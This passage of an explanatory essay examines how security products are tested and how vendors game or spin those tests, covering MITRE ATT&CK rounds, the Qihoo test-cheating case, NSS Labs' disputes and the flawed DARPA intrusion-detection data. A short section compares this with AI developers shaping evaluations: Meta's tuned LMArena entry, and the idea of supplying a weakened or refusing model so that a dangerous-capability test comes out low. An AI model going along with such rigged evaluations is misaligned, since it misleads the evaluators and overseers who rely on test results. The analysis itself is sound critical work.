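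Palo Alto Networks made a similar choice for the Carbanak and FIN7 round. SentinelOne had higher visibility, so Palo Alto Networks claimed the best detection rate among products that also had a perfect protection score. It also added its 100% for protection to its 86% for analytic coverage and presented 186% as the best combined result. This sum gives 10 protection tests as much weight as 174 substeps, a weighting that nothing in MITRE's method supports. Microsoft counted the protection tests in which a product blocked the attack at the earliest possible stage, and put itself at the top by that measure.

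### Four formulas for the same data

Shen and colleagues propose four measures that separate some of these choices. Each can describe either one product's results across the attack or one technique's results across all products. For a product, the measures are as follows.

- Visibility: V = Sᵥ / Sₜ, where Sᵥ is the number of visible substeps and Sₜ is the total number of substeps.
- Analytic coverage: A = Sₐ / Sᵥ, where Sₐ is the number of substeps with something better than telemetry.
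- Confidence: C = (4 × technique + 3 × tactic + 2 × general + 1 × telemetry) / (4 × Sᵥ), where each word stands for the number of substeps in that category.
- Quality: Q = Sₘ / Sᵥ, where Sₘ is the number of visible substeps without a delay or a configuration change.

Only the first formula divides by the total number of substeps. The other three divide by the number the product saw, so a product that saw one substep and identified its technique at once would score 100% on all three. In the Carbanak and FIN7 round, FireEye's product had an analytic coverage of 90.3% but a slightly below-average visibility of 78.2%. Multiplying visibility by analytic coverage gives the share of all substeps with an alert, which for FireEye was about 71%.

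MITRE's own analytic coverage is a count of substeps, which vendors usually divide by the total number of substeps. Shen and colleagues' version always gives a higher percentage for products that missed substeps. It gives SentinelOne the same percentage because its product missed none.

The confidence measure is meant to reward detailed alerts. Suppose an attack has 120 substeps and two products each see 100 of them, so that both have a visibility of 83.3%. Product P identifies the technique for 60 substeps and has only telemetry for the other 40. Product R flags all 100 as malicious but never explains why or how the attacker acted. Their confidence scores are

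C(P) = (4 × 60 + 1 × 40) / (4 × 100) = 280 / 400 = 70%

C(R) = (2 × 100) / (4 × 100) = 200 / 400 = 50%.

Analytic coverage reverses the order, with 60% for P and 100% for R. Both orders are valid because P's alerts give better explanations, while R raises an alert for every visible action.

The result for confidence also depends on the weights, which are arbitrary. Shen and colleagues say they chose 1 to 4 "intuitively" and that others could adjust them. These weights treat going from telemetry to a general alert as worth the same as going from an alert that names the attacker's aim to one that names the method. A small company might care far more about getting an alert at all. If it gave general alerts a weight of 3, the same as tactic alerts, R would score 75% and overtake P.

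The quality measure has a similar problem because it treats all delays and configuration changes alike. For each affected substep, WithSecure's forgotten sensor lowers the score as much as a rule written after the attack. But in the Carbanak and FIN7 round, the measure did show large differences that a buyer looking only at visibility would have missed. OpenText scored around 60%, while SentinelOne and CyCraft came close to 100%.

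### Should MITRE publish one score?

One argument for an official score is that unofficial ones appear anyway. Shread published his ranking 13 days after the Carbanak and FIN7 results came out. MITRE itself had begun to give each vendor's totals for visibility, telemetry coverage, analytic coverage and detections, and CyCraft remarked that MITRE had "indirectly created a score" after saying it would not. A writer at Trend Micro described MITRE's position as "we do the tests, you interpret the data". Although he had studied the data, some vendors' posts almost persuaded him that they had done well when they had not. Most buyers have less time and training than he did, and depend more on vendors' marketing departments.

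One argument against a score is that buyers want different things. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* gives the example of searching through files and folders, which both intruders and ordinary employees do. Many companies would want a record of this but no alert. If a score rewarded the highest category for every substep, a product that suited these companies would lose points, and one that raised needless alerts might rank first.

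Vendors could also game a score. If MITRE ranked products by analytic coverage, a vendor could improve its rank by turning telemetry into alerts, whether or not customers wanted them. According to Palo Alto Networks' guide, MITRE compares its decisions about categories across vendors for consistency, but they still depend on human judgement. A few disputed substeps could therefore decide the order of two similar products.

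Another reason for the policy, according to Shread, is that vendors are more willing to take part if MITRE doesn't rank them. That argument is weaker now that Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks have withdrawn from the 2025 round anyway. Lex Crumpton, an engineer at MITRE, told Dark Reading in an interview reposted by MITRE that the evaluations are less about grades than about improving products and companies' defences. That is a good reason for MITRE's staff not to spend time on rankings, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between products that all advertise 100%.

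MITRE could settle most of the arguments about counting, without ranking vendors, by publishing one standard percentage for each product, such as the share of all substeps with an alert in the first run. It could list the false positives, delays and "not applicable" substeps beside it. CrowdStrike's figure for the Carbanak and FIN7 round would then have been at most 36.8%, whatever its headline claimed. Buyers could still prefer products with fewer alerts, but vendors might start tuning their products to raise the percentage.

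## How do vendors prepare for the test, and how have testers responded?

Only some of the ways vendors prepare for MITRE's tests help their customers. A vendor may fix a weakness that real attackers could have used, which helps customers. It may tune its product only for the test, for instance with settings that trigger so many alerts that no customer would keep them. Or it may submit a product that differs from the one its customers get. All three can produce the same published result.

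### Improving a product or tuning it for the test

MITRE wants vendors to improve their products for the test. Clancy told Infosecurity Magazine that vendors can upgrade them while preparing and again after they get their results. ESET, a security company that took part in 2024, says in its published account of the round that its product detected every step and most of the meaningful substeps while raising few alerts. It adds that most of the substeps it missed, such as single requests from a program to the operating system, would have been of little or no use to an analyst. Like any vendor, ESET has an interest in calling what it missed unimportant, but if it is right, adding alerts for those substeps would have raised its detection count and made its product worse.

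This evidence comes from MITRE and a vendor, both of which want the test to look useful. A better check would be to run a product's old and new versions against an attack MITRE had not announced.

A vendor preparing for a named attacker may improve its product generally or only tune it to the test. Suppose the vendor learns that MITRE will imitate a group known for stealing passwords with a particular tool. A rule that recognises the tool's file name will work if MITRE uses the same name, but will fail once an attacker changes it. A rule that detects any unusual program reading stored passwords will catch other groups too. Both rules would produce the same alert in MITRE's results.

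In an interview that MITRE reposted, Crumpton says vendors also receive a document on techniques and scope, but not the final choice of techniques. A vendor that prepares for everything in the document will probably improve its product, because real groups use those techniques against its customers. The configuration changes that MITRE allows after the first run are harder to judge, because readers can see that a vendor wrote a new rule but not whether its customers ever received it.

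### Alerting on almost everything

Forrester says a vendor claiming 100% has probably done at least one of three things, one of which is turning on settings that are unrealistic outside the test. Techzine says vendors in the 2024 round chose settings to match MITRE's criteria, and that some turned all kinds of background noise into alerts. Neither names a vendor or describes the settings, so deliberate tuning in that round remains an allegation.

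The alert counts from 2024 are public, however. According to Forrester, one vendor's product raised more than a million alerts in three scenarios, far more than any security team could read. Even among alerts that the products rated high or critical, one vendor had over 5,000 while others had fewer than 10. The counts don't show whether a vendor made its product more sensitive for the test or whether its customers get the same noise every day.

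MITRE's new false-positive measure showed that some products' detections did little to distinguish attacks from harmless activity. Palo Alto Networks says that the 2024 round included 20 harmless actions in the detection phase and 30 in the protection phase, all imitating normal business activity. Booth said in the CyberScoop interview that MITRE reposted that some vendors detected 100% of the attack but also had a 90% false-positive rate.

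Subtracting one rate from the other shows how well a product told attacks from ordinary work:

J = D − F,

where D is the share of attack actions that set off an alert and F is the share of harmless actions that did. A product that raises an alert for everything has a D and an F of 100%, so its J is zero. A product that raises alerts at random also has a J of about zero. The products in Booth's example score 10 percentage points, even though their vendors could truthfully advertise 100% detection. The products that Booth said had higher false-positive rates than detection rates have a negative J, which means that they were more likely to raise an alert for a harmless action than for a hostile one.

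These figures are rough. With 20 harmless actions, each false positive adds 5 percentage points to the rate, and a different choice of actions could change a product's result considerably.

In 2025, products from CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised only a handful of alerts in each scenario, while those from Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds, many of low or medium severity. Forrester says the products with fewer alerts did not necessarily detect less, because they grouped related alerts into single cases. Grouping is probably a real improvement, since it helps analysts in any incident. MITRE doesn't deserve all the credit, because Forrester describes grouping as an industry-wide trend.

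### The product that Qihoo's customers did not have

In 2015 three antivirus testing labs found that Qihoo 360, a Chinese vendor, had submitted a specially configured product for testing. Qihoo's software had four engines, the components that decide whether a file is malicious. One came from a rival, Bitdefender, and another, called QVM, was Qihoo's own. According to the labs' joint statement, *AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*, every version that Qihoo submitted had the Bitdefender engine on and QVM off. As far as the labs could determine, every version generally available in Qihoo's main markets had QVM on and the Bitdefender engine off.

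The labs said that customers therefore got considerably weaker protection and probably more false alarms than the tests suggested. They withdrew all the awards they had given Qihoo that year. Customers could have switched on the Bitdefender engine themselves, but most people never change their settings, which is why most tests use the defaults. The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015) reports that the heads of the three labs thought the cheating had undermined the value of such tests.

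Qihoo denied giving the labs a different version of its software and stopped taking part in their tests, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. The labs say that Qihoo had confirmed, after several requests, that the engine settings differed from the default. Both statements could be literally true if Qihoo meant that the program was the same and only its settings had changed. Qihoo also admitted to other adjustments for the tests, such as sending the product's online lookups to servers closer to the labs.

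Qihoo in turn accused two Chinese rivals, Baidu and Tencent. The labs found markers carrying the names of test labs in both companies' products, but also found similar ones in Qihoo's. They saw no evidence that the markers gave Baidu or Tencent a significant advantage, and both companies had good reasons for including them. Within a week, however, the labs censured Tencent for optimising its products to do well in tests of how much they slow a computer down (Graham Cluley, *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests*). The testers said these changes could make the products worse at detecting real malware.

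In October 2017, AV-TEST dealt with optional engines by issuing two certificates for the same version of Qihoo's software, one for the default engine and one for a set-up using engines from Avira and Bitdefender. Buyers could then see which settings had earned each certificate.

The labs could prove their case by comparing the submitted product with the one that ordinary users downloaded. That comparison is harder with an EDR product, because the vendor's own staff set it up on MITRE's network and each customer may configure it differently. Forrester and Techzine complain about settings in MITRE's rounds, but neither accuses a vendor of swapping products.

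### CrowdStrike against NSS Labs

A tester that works without the vendor's help can make the opposite mistake and test a product with weaker settings than customers use. NSS Labs, an American testing company, eventually admitted doing this with CrowdStrike's Falcon.

CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs in 2016 to test Falcon privately, and the two companies quarrelled over the quality of the tests. NSS Labs then prepared a public test using a copy of Falcon obtained through another company. CrowdStrike's licence terms barred customers from letting outsiders use the product and from doing "any competitive analysis" of it. On 10 February 2017, four days before NSS Labs was due to present the results at a large security conference, CrowdStrike sued to stop publication.

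In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.* (2017), the US District Court for the District of Delaware refused to block publication of the test results. The judge found that CrowdStrike was unlikely to win on any of its claims and that the public had "a very real interest" in information about products on the market. The judge reasoned that if the results were wrong, CrowdStrike could rebut them publicly, and readers would learn how far to trust NSS Labs in future. The judge also accepted that a testing company could hardly survive if vendors could block publication whenever they disputed a result.

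The results that the court had described as "likely true" were wrong. In May 2019, as part of a confidential settlement, NSS Labs retracted them and apologised. In a statement quoted in Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019), NSS Labs said that the testing was incomplete and that Falcon had not been set up with its prevention features on. A statement agreed in a settlement is weaker evidence than an independent review, because outsiders can't know what each side gave up for it. Still, the admission about the settings is specific, and it was damaging for a company that sold its expertise in testing.

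The judge's reasoning is sound, even though the results turned out to be flawed. If vendors could suppress every result they disputed, they would suppress accurate ones too. But a public rebuttal is a slow remedy, since NSS Labs took more than two years to withdraw the result.

### Should vendors see the test plan?

In September 2018, NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). The suit's central allegation was that the vendors had conspired to restrict testing of their products, according to CyberScoop's *NSS Labs files antitrust suit against multiple cybersecurity vendors*. CrowdStrike called the suit "baseless", and ESET and AMTSO denied the claims.

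Much of the argument was about a standard AMTSO had adopted that May, which requires testers who follow it to show vendors their test plans in advance. NSS Labs argued that vendors could then tailor their products to the threats in the plan, and that the standard defeated the purpose of independent testing. In its foreword to the standard, AMTSO argues that tests are more likely to be fair if testers and vendors discuss the product and the method, and that opaque tests can make vendors spend money on satisfying the tester instead of on detecting threats.

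The Falcon retraction gives some support to AMTSO, because a vendor that saw how a tester had set up its product could have pointed out that the prevention features were off, even without seeing the attacks. Testers could let vendors check the settings and still keep the attacks secret, which would avoid both NSS Labs' mistake and the tailoring that it feared.

The antitrust case did not resolve whether advance notice helps vendors cheat. In June 2019 the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* urged the court not to assume that AMTSO qualified for the legal protection Congress gives to standards bodies. Such a body must balance the interests of different groups, and AMTSO had conceded that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. That August the judge dismissed the complaint but let NSS Labs revise it. The US District Court for the Northern District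 of California's *NSS Labs, Inc. v. Symantec Corporation* notes that the standard was voluntary and that NSS Labs was not following it. ESET, one of the accused vendors, had voted against the standard.

NSS Labs dropped the suit in December 2019 instead of revising it. Earlier that year, according to TechTarget's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*, it had hidden the names of vendors with low scores in its endpoint test report. Buyers could therefore no longer learn from the report which products had done badly. NSS Labs' chief executive described the new approach as "promote, not demote". TechTarget doesn't say whether the lawsuits led to this change.

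### Three vendors leave MITRE's test

Vendors that dislike a MITRE evaluation can decline to take part instead of going to court. Microsoft announced on 13 June 2025 that it would not participate in that year's round, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks made similar announcements on 12 September.

All three said they had better uses for their resources. Microsoft wanted to focus on new products and its Secure Future Initiative. SentinelOne (2025) wanted its engineers to work on customer projects and its product plans, though it praised MITRE's evaluations for setting the standard. Palo Alto Networks also wanted to speed up product development. In the same statement, it advertised its 100% results from MITRE's previous two rounds and its recent results from two other testers, so it had not lost all interest in outside testing.

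MITRE largely accepted these explanations. Clancy, who said he was in close contact with the three vendors, agreed that the evaluations take up a lot of their staff's time. He added that MITRE tries to make each round harder than the last and may have gone too far. A product manager at ManageEngine, another security company, singled out the new cloud attacks and the alert counts, which MITRE has included since 2024, as burdens.

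Others thought the test had become mostly a publicity exercise. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, called it "vendor theater", in which companies spend heavily to get good press rather than to improve security. CrowdStrike nonetheless took part in 2025 and advertised a perfect result.

The difficulty of the 2025 test can explain only part of the decline. The number of vendors had already fallen from about 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024, before it dropped to 11 in 2025. Even if Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks had stayed, only 14 would have taken part. CrowdStrike missed the 2024 round. A Reddit user who claimed to work there suggested that it did so because the evaluation came soon after the global outage that July, which had affected its product.

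Vendors' own earlier results may also lead them to withdraw. A vendor that has already scored 100% can at best repeat it, and if it scores lower, its competitors can advertise the drop. Palo Alto Networks had scored 100%, although it did not give this as a reason for withdrawing. In December 2024, six months before it withdrew, Microsoft was still using that year's results to promote its product.

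### SE Labs' PIVOT programme

On 15 September 2026 SE Labs, a British testing company, launched a rival programme called PIVOT (Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics). Poireault reports that the company's hackers had been attacking vendors' products in a London laboratory since July and were due to finish in October. SE Labs plans to publish the results in January 2027. Confirmed participants include Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos.

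PIVOT follows each attack from the intruder's first access to the theft or destruction of data, and records how far the intruder gets. Suppose two products both raise an alert when an intruder steals a password, but the first then cuts the intruder off while the second lets them move on to the next computer. The products would score the same on a count of detections, but PIVOT would record that the intruder got further against the second.

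SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics* says the testers keep the names of the hacking groups secret until testing is over. Vendors can still prepare for well-known groups in general, but they don't know which ones will be in the test.

SE Labs also plans to show its evidence to analysts at Forrester and at Gartner, a similar firm, before it publishes the results. Its chief executive, Simon Edwards, says this means buyers will not have to choose between believing SE Labs and believing the vendors. Showing analysts the evidence could make it riskier for vendors to advertise misleading percentages, because the analysts could contradict them.

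However, the analysts can't examine products that nobody tested. Microsoft and SentinelOne are not among the vendors that SE Labs has named. SE Labs says Cisco and Trend Micro took part in the pilot, but they are not on the published list for the full test, which may be incomplete. SE Labs also says that feedback from the pilot's participants is shaping the full programme. Such feedback can correct a tester's mistakes, but it also gives the companies being tested some influence over the test's design.

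### When the tested party can say no

Voluntary participation distorts results because vendors have a good idea of how they will do. Those that expect a strong result can take part for the free publicity, while those that expect a weak one can stay away to avoid embarrassment. The products in the published results are likely to be better, on average, than those on the market as a whole.

The same effect can create a false trend. Suppose 18 vendors take part in a test, and 6 products detect 95% of the attack while the other 12 detect 40%. The average is

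(6 × 95% + 12 × 40%) / 18 ≈ 58%.

If the 12 weaker vendors skip the next year's test, the average rises to 95%, even though no product has improved. Something like this may have happened at MITRE. Techzine reports that about two thirds of the vendors in the 2024 round detected less than half of the attack, while the average in 2025 was almost 100%, after the weaker participants had left. That would also explain how a test that MITRE feared was too hard produced nearly perfect results. Some of the remaining vendors may have improved, but we can't tell how much from the averages, because both the vendors and the attacks had changed.

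Vendors may also be able to see their results before deciding whether to publish them, as Cisco and Check Point may have done when they kept theirs out of MITRE's 2023 round. A buyer can't tell whether such a vendor did badly or had some other reason for withholding its results, and the published average excludes them either way.

AI developers have similar choices, as Meta's use of the website LMArena shows. Visitors to LMArena compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high score there for its new model, Llama 4 Maverick. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had customised to appeal to voters, not the version that the public could download. Meta's announcement called the tested version experimental, but LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer,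 and it changed its rules.

Meta could also choose among many results. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the company had tested 27 private versions on the site before the release. LMArena disputed parts of the paper, but it does let developers test unreleased models. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations too high. A reader who saw only that score could not correct for the other 26.

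Developers can also influence what evaluators publish about dangerous abilities. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, disclosed in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. Readers therefore had to trust METR that the report was complete, much as MITRE's readers have to trust that a vendor's settings are realistic. The disclosure does not show that OpenAI removed anything.

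For AI, however, the bias may go in either direction. A security vendor always wants its product to detect more. An AI developer may want a high hacking score to sell its model to security teams, or a low one to show that the model is below the threshold in its own safety policy. A developer that wanted a low score could give evaluators too little time, a poor harness, or a version that refuses most requests. The antivirus labs caught Qihoo by comparing its test version with the public one. An evaluator can do the same with a released AI model, but before release the evaluator has only the version and access that the developer provides.

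## Do results from a scripted attack carry over to other attacks?

A result from a scripted attack is a good guide to what would happen if somebody repeated the same attack on the same network, but a weaker one if the attacker's methods, the network or the defending staff change. Tests of security software since 1998 show how much weaker it can be.

### The case for scripts

A script keeps the attack the same for every product, which is why NetSPI, a company that sells security testing, calls MITRE's evaluations partly a science experiment. A free-form red team, by contrast, might enter one company through a forgotten server and another through a phishing email, so the difference in results may come from the route rather than the defences.

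Testers who follow a script also know exactly what they did and when, so they can count the actions a product missed. This is rarely possible after a real break-in because nobody has a full list of what the intruder did. Testers can also repeat a missed action to see whether a vendor's fix works, as MITRE does in its retests.

Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, relied on these advantages two decades before MITRE's first round. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid the laboratory to test intrusion detection systems, which watch computers or networks for signs of attack. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues describes the 1998 test and gives its main aim as helping developers find and remove weaknesses.

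### Old attacks and new ones

The laboratory designed its 1999 test mainly to see whether systems could detect attacks that were new to them. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes the network it built for a fictional air force base, where software imitated hundreds of programmers, secretaries and managers sending email and browsing the web. The laboratory hid more than 200 attacks of 58 types in this traffic. Eight research groups tuned their systems on three weeks of traffic, then looked for unlabelled attacks in another two weeks.

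When limited to 10 false alarms a day, the best systems detected 72% of the undisguised attacks the laboratory had already used in 1998, but only 19% of the new ones. Every system missed ten of the attack types completely.

Part of the drop may have come from the participants' inexperience with Windows NT logs, rather than from the novelty of the attacks. Many of the new attacks targeted Windows NT, which the laboratory had only just added to the test. A later analysis found that simple rules could have detected all but two of the Windows NT attacks with few false alarms. This supports the case for scripts, because the researchers could return to the same recorded attacks and work out how to detect them.

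The laboratory also disguised some of its old attacks without changing the attacker's aim. Systems that monitored only network traffic often missed the disguised versions because their rules described the originals. Some systems detected fast network scans but missed slow ones, which often gave the attacker just as much information.

Lippmann and colleagues argue that failures like these depend little on the details of the test. A system that never examines a certain kind of traffic will miss an attack that shows up only there, whatever else is happening on the network. But they warn that the false alarm rates in their test may not match those of any real site, because false alarms depend on the ordinary traffic. Successful detections need similar caution, because a system may raise the right alarm for a reason that exists only in the laboratory.

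### McHugh's objections

McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) criticises almost every part of the DARPA tests, though it calls them the only large-scale attempt at an objective evaluation that McHugh knew of. McHugh mainly objects that the laboratory had published no evidence that its simulated traffic would set off false alarms in the same way as real traffic. Real internet traffic is full of odd and malformed data from faulty software, and some of this data looks like an attack. As far as McHugh could tell, the laboratory had not tried to include such data.

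The fictional base also had very little traffic. McHugh estimated an average of a few tens of kilobits per second for a site that supposedly had hundreds of workstations, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged 500 kilobits per second. The laboratory counted false alarms per day, and a busier network gives a system more chances to raise one. If false alarms grow in proportion to traffic, a system that raises 10 a day at 50 kilobits per second will raise 100 a day at 500.

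Lippmann and colleagues say their traffic level was typical of Air Force data from 1998. They also shaped the content to produce about as many false alarms as the Air Force was getting from its own detection system. That answers part of the objection, but a different system might respond to features of the traffic that the Air Force's system did not respond to.

The mix of attacks was another problem. Only 64 of the 311 attacks in the 1998 data were scans and other probes, although probes were by far the most common hostile activity in real reports. A system that detects 90% of probes and 30% of everything else would detect about 42% of attacks in the laboratory's mix, but 84% on a network where nine attacks in ten are probes.

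Finally, nearly all the attacks targeted a few machines. Participants who noticed this in the training data could have configured their systems to ignore the rest of the network, though McHugh does not accuse anyone of doing so. Ignoring it would have cut false alarms without making the systems any better.

Even the ranking of systems may change when the test changes. McHugh quotes Stephen Moshier, an early researcher on software that picks out words in recorded speech. Moshier found that comparisons between techniques were generally invalid because a different set of recordings gave a different outcome. The results became consistent only when he used a much larger set.

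### A detector that worked for the wrong reason

McHugh had shown only that the simulated traffic might mislead. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, tested whether it did by building a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". Computers send data over a network in small packets, each with a header of technical details such as the sender's address. The detector checked a single byte of each packet that opened a connection. During training, it recorded which values of that byte occurred. Afterwards, it raised an alarm whenever a new value appeared.

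One version examined the time-to-live counter, a number in the header that stops lost packets from circulating for ever. It detected attacks as follows.

1. The sending computer sets the counter to a starting value, and each router that passes the packet on subtracts one.
2. Lincoln Laboratory generated its attacks and its ordinary traffic on different physical machines, even where the packets carried the same sender's address.
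3. Many attack packets arrived with a counter one lower than that of ordinary packets. Mahoney and Chan believe that the separate machines were the cause, and a single extra router on the way would be enough.
4. The attack-free training traffic contained only 9 of the 256 possible values. Several unrelated attacks had values of 253 or 126, which were not among the nine.
5. The detector therefore raised an alarm when those attacks began, although the counter had nothing to do with what the attacks did.

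This version caught 24 of 177 attacks with 4 false alarms. Mahoney and Chan then mixed in an equal number of hours of real traffic from a university server. That traffic contained 177 different values of the counter, so an unfamiliar value was no longer a sign of the laboratory's attack machine. The detector now caught 5 attacks and raised 43 false alarms.

The best version of the detector looked at one part of the sender's address and caught 79 attacks, or 45%, which would have put it among the leading systems in the 1999 evaluation. The simulated base had received connections from only 29 outside addresses during the training weeks, so almost any new address belonged to an attacker. The university server had received connections from 24,924 addresses, and when its traffic was added to the simulated traffic, the same detector caught no attacks.

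Serious systems benefited from the same flaws. Mahoney and Chan tested five, four of them their own, and judged whether each detection made sense given how the attack worked. One of their own systems caught 87 attacks in the simulated traffic, and 49 of those detections made sense. In the mixed traffic it caught 30, and 25 made sense. Mixing in real traffic removed most of the spurious detections, but also about half of the plausible ones.

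These figures come from one university server and depend on criteria that the researchers call somewhat subjective. They also concern network traffic. Mahoney and Chan thought that the logs from the attacked computers might be unaffected, since real machines running real software had produced them. EDR products mainly use records from the computers themselves, so the time-to-live flaw would probably not help them in a MITRE round. But an attack can still stand out in a laboratory where few people do ordinary work, so MITRE's addition of harmless activity in 2024 was an important improvement.

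Researchers kept using the DARPA data long after these flaws were known. *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) describes the data as widely used ten years after the test. Brown and colleagues easily found many of the same artefacts with a new tool.

### One technique, two results

The share of products that record a technique can change greatly when the attacker uses it in a different way. In MITRE's Carbanak and FIN7 round, every product recorded Archive Collected Data, the ATT&CK technique of packing stolen files together before sending them out. In the Wizard Spider and Sandworm round, only one product in 30 did. Shen and colleagues attribute the fall to a difference in procedure and conclude that a technique is too coarse a unit for measuring what a product can detect.

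Their explanation is more convincing than the alternatives. Average visibility was about 80% in both rounds, so the products had not become worse in general. New participants can't account for the fall either. Only 37 vendors took part in MITRE's first four rounds, so at least 22 of them must have been in both of these. At least 21 vendors therefore had a product that recorded the technique in the earlier round and missed it in the later one.

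A buyer who saw the 100% might have concluded that archiving needed no further work. NetSPI, which sells testing of many procedures for each technique, recommends such testing to avoid this mistake.

Testers need to try many procedures to show that a product detects most of those in use. Suppose they draw procedures at random from all those in use, and the product detects every one they try. If the product detects a share p of all procedures, the chance of n detections in a row is pⁿ. One detection is compatible with almost any p. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten detections in a row rule out values of p below about 74%, and it takes 59 to show that the product detects at least 95% of procedures.

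Even this overstates how well results from a scripted attack carry over to other attacks. MITRE takes its procedures from the public record of one or two groups, so they are not a random sample. A real attacker won't choose procedures at random either. A product's average result matters less than its weakest point if an intruder can find out which procedures it misses.

### Isolated steps and connected attacks

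MITRE's 2022 results also suggested that products block an action less often when testers take it out of context. Twenty-two vendors took part in the protection tests, and 21 of their products (95.5%) stopped each of the first two attacks. For Tests 3 to 6, MITRE took actions that had formed one connected attack on a single computer in the detection run and ran them as separate pieces. The share of products that stopped the attack fell to 72.7% in Test 3, 54.5% in Test 4 and 68.2% in Test 5.

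Shen and colleagues conclude that products need to detect several linked actions before they can block anything with confidence. A program that copies system settings may be harmless, but it is much more suspicious if it arrived from an unknown server a minute earlier.

However, isolation alone did not always lower protection, since 90.9% of the products blocked Test 6, which was also an isolated piece. The actions in the three tests with lower protection were also harder for products to judge. Test 4 had only two steps, both copying system information. Tests 4 and 5 imitated administrators' work, and Test 3 used a quiet method of keeping access to the computer. Products might have let these actions through even within a longer attack.

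A longer attack also gives a product more chances. Suppose a product has a 60% chance of blocking each step and can't connect one step with another. If the steps are independent, its chance of stopping a five-step attack somewhere is

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%.

Testing a single step in isolation would give a protection rate of 60%. The product would appear to benefit from context only because it had five attempts.

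To separate these explanations, testers would have to run the same actions with blocking switched on, once as part of the full attack and once alone, and compare how often products block each action. MITRE's 2022 results don't include that comparison. If products do rely on context, short tests such as the micro-emulations MITRE introduced in 2024 understate how well products would stop a complete intrusion.

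### Different labels for the same behaviour

Applying a result from one attack to another because both use the same technique also requires people to agree on which technique they are looking at. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) compares the detection rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. A detection rule describes a pattern of activity that should raise an alert, and vendors label most of their rules with ATT&CK techniques.

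The researchers found 37 threats, such as pieces of malware or hacking groups, named in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of them, no two products shared a technique label. The labels matched completely for only one threat. Across all 37 threats, the products agreed on 37 of 296 labels, or 12.5%.

These figures don't measure how often products label identical behaviour differently, because a hacking group does many things and two vendors may have written rules for different parts of its activity. Virkud and colleagues acknowledge this and look at several pairs of rules that do overlap, but they don't estimate how common such pairs are. In one pair, almost identical rules from Elastic and Splunk raise an alert when a certain Windows network tool runs with particular options. Elastic labels the behaviour as communication between the attacker and a hijacked computer, while Splunk labels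 it as data theft. An analyst could therefore interpret the intruder's aim differently depending on which product the company had bought.

A MITRE staff member told the researchers that such variety might even be good. Virkud and colleagues agree that it does little harm when experienced analysts use the labels to explain an alert. It also does little harm to comparisons within a MITRE round, because MITRE itself ties each substep to a technique. The labels are much less reliable for measuring coverage or comparing attacks in separate reports, including reports of AI misuse.

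Coverage also counts low-risk rules, even though analysts are less likely to act on their alerts. Each of the three products had rules for about half of the techniques in ATT&CK. When Virkud and colleagues counted only the rules that Splunk and Elastic rated as high risk, their coverage fell to about a quarter.

### Two organisations under the same kind of attack

A product's alert protects a company only if somebody acts on it. In August 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published the results of two red-team exercises it had run at the same time with similar methods. The target that provided government services detected nothing, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). The target in the water sector noticed the opening phishing attack and cut off the affected workstations within 2 to 20 minutes.

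The first organisation did have endpoint security tools, and some raised alerts about the red team, but thousands of false alarms from normal business activity buried them. Its several security teams could not see each other's information, and its analysts had little authority to act. They dismissed one genuine alert as a false alarm after failing to find out who owned the server. MITRE would probably have counted that alert as a detection.

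The second organisation's quick response did not make its network secure. After the red team lost access, CISA's contacts there restored it by running the team's program on an ordinary computer. The team then took control of the system that manages accounts across the network, as it did at the first organisation. The Hacker News reports that CISA attributed the difference in detection to people and processes.

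A simple formula shows how this can happen even if laboratory scores are accurate:

P(response) = P(alert) × P(staff act in time, given an alert).

Suppose one organisation has a product that raises an alert in 95% of attacks, but its staff act on only 2% of those alerts. It will respond to about 2% of attacks. Another organisation has a product that raises an alert in only 70% of attacks, but its staff act on 90% of the alerts, so it responds to 63% of attacks. The first organisation has the better product but responds to far fewer attacks. A test of products alone would measure only how often they raise alerts.

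We can't judge from the two exercises whether laboratory scores are right or wrong. The organisations differed in their staff and networks as well as their tools, and the red team adapted its attack to what it found at each. A fair check would compare many organisations that had similar staff and networks but used products with different scores. Two cases are also too few to estimate the detection rate with any precision. If one of two randomly chosen organisations detects an attack, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of all organisations that would detect it runs from about 1% to 99%.

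### Scores and breach rates

None of the studies above links products' evaluation scores to how often their customers are breached, and there may be no published study that does. Some buyers assume the link anyway. A company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that its customers often took 90% coverage of ATT&CK to mean "90% secure". The company valued ATT&CK for explaining incidents rather than predicting them.

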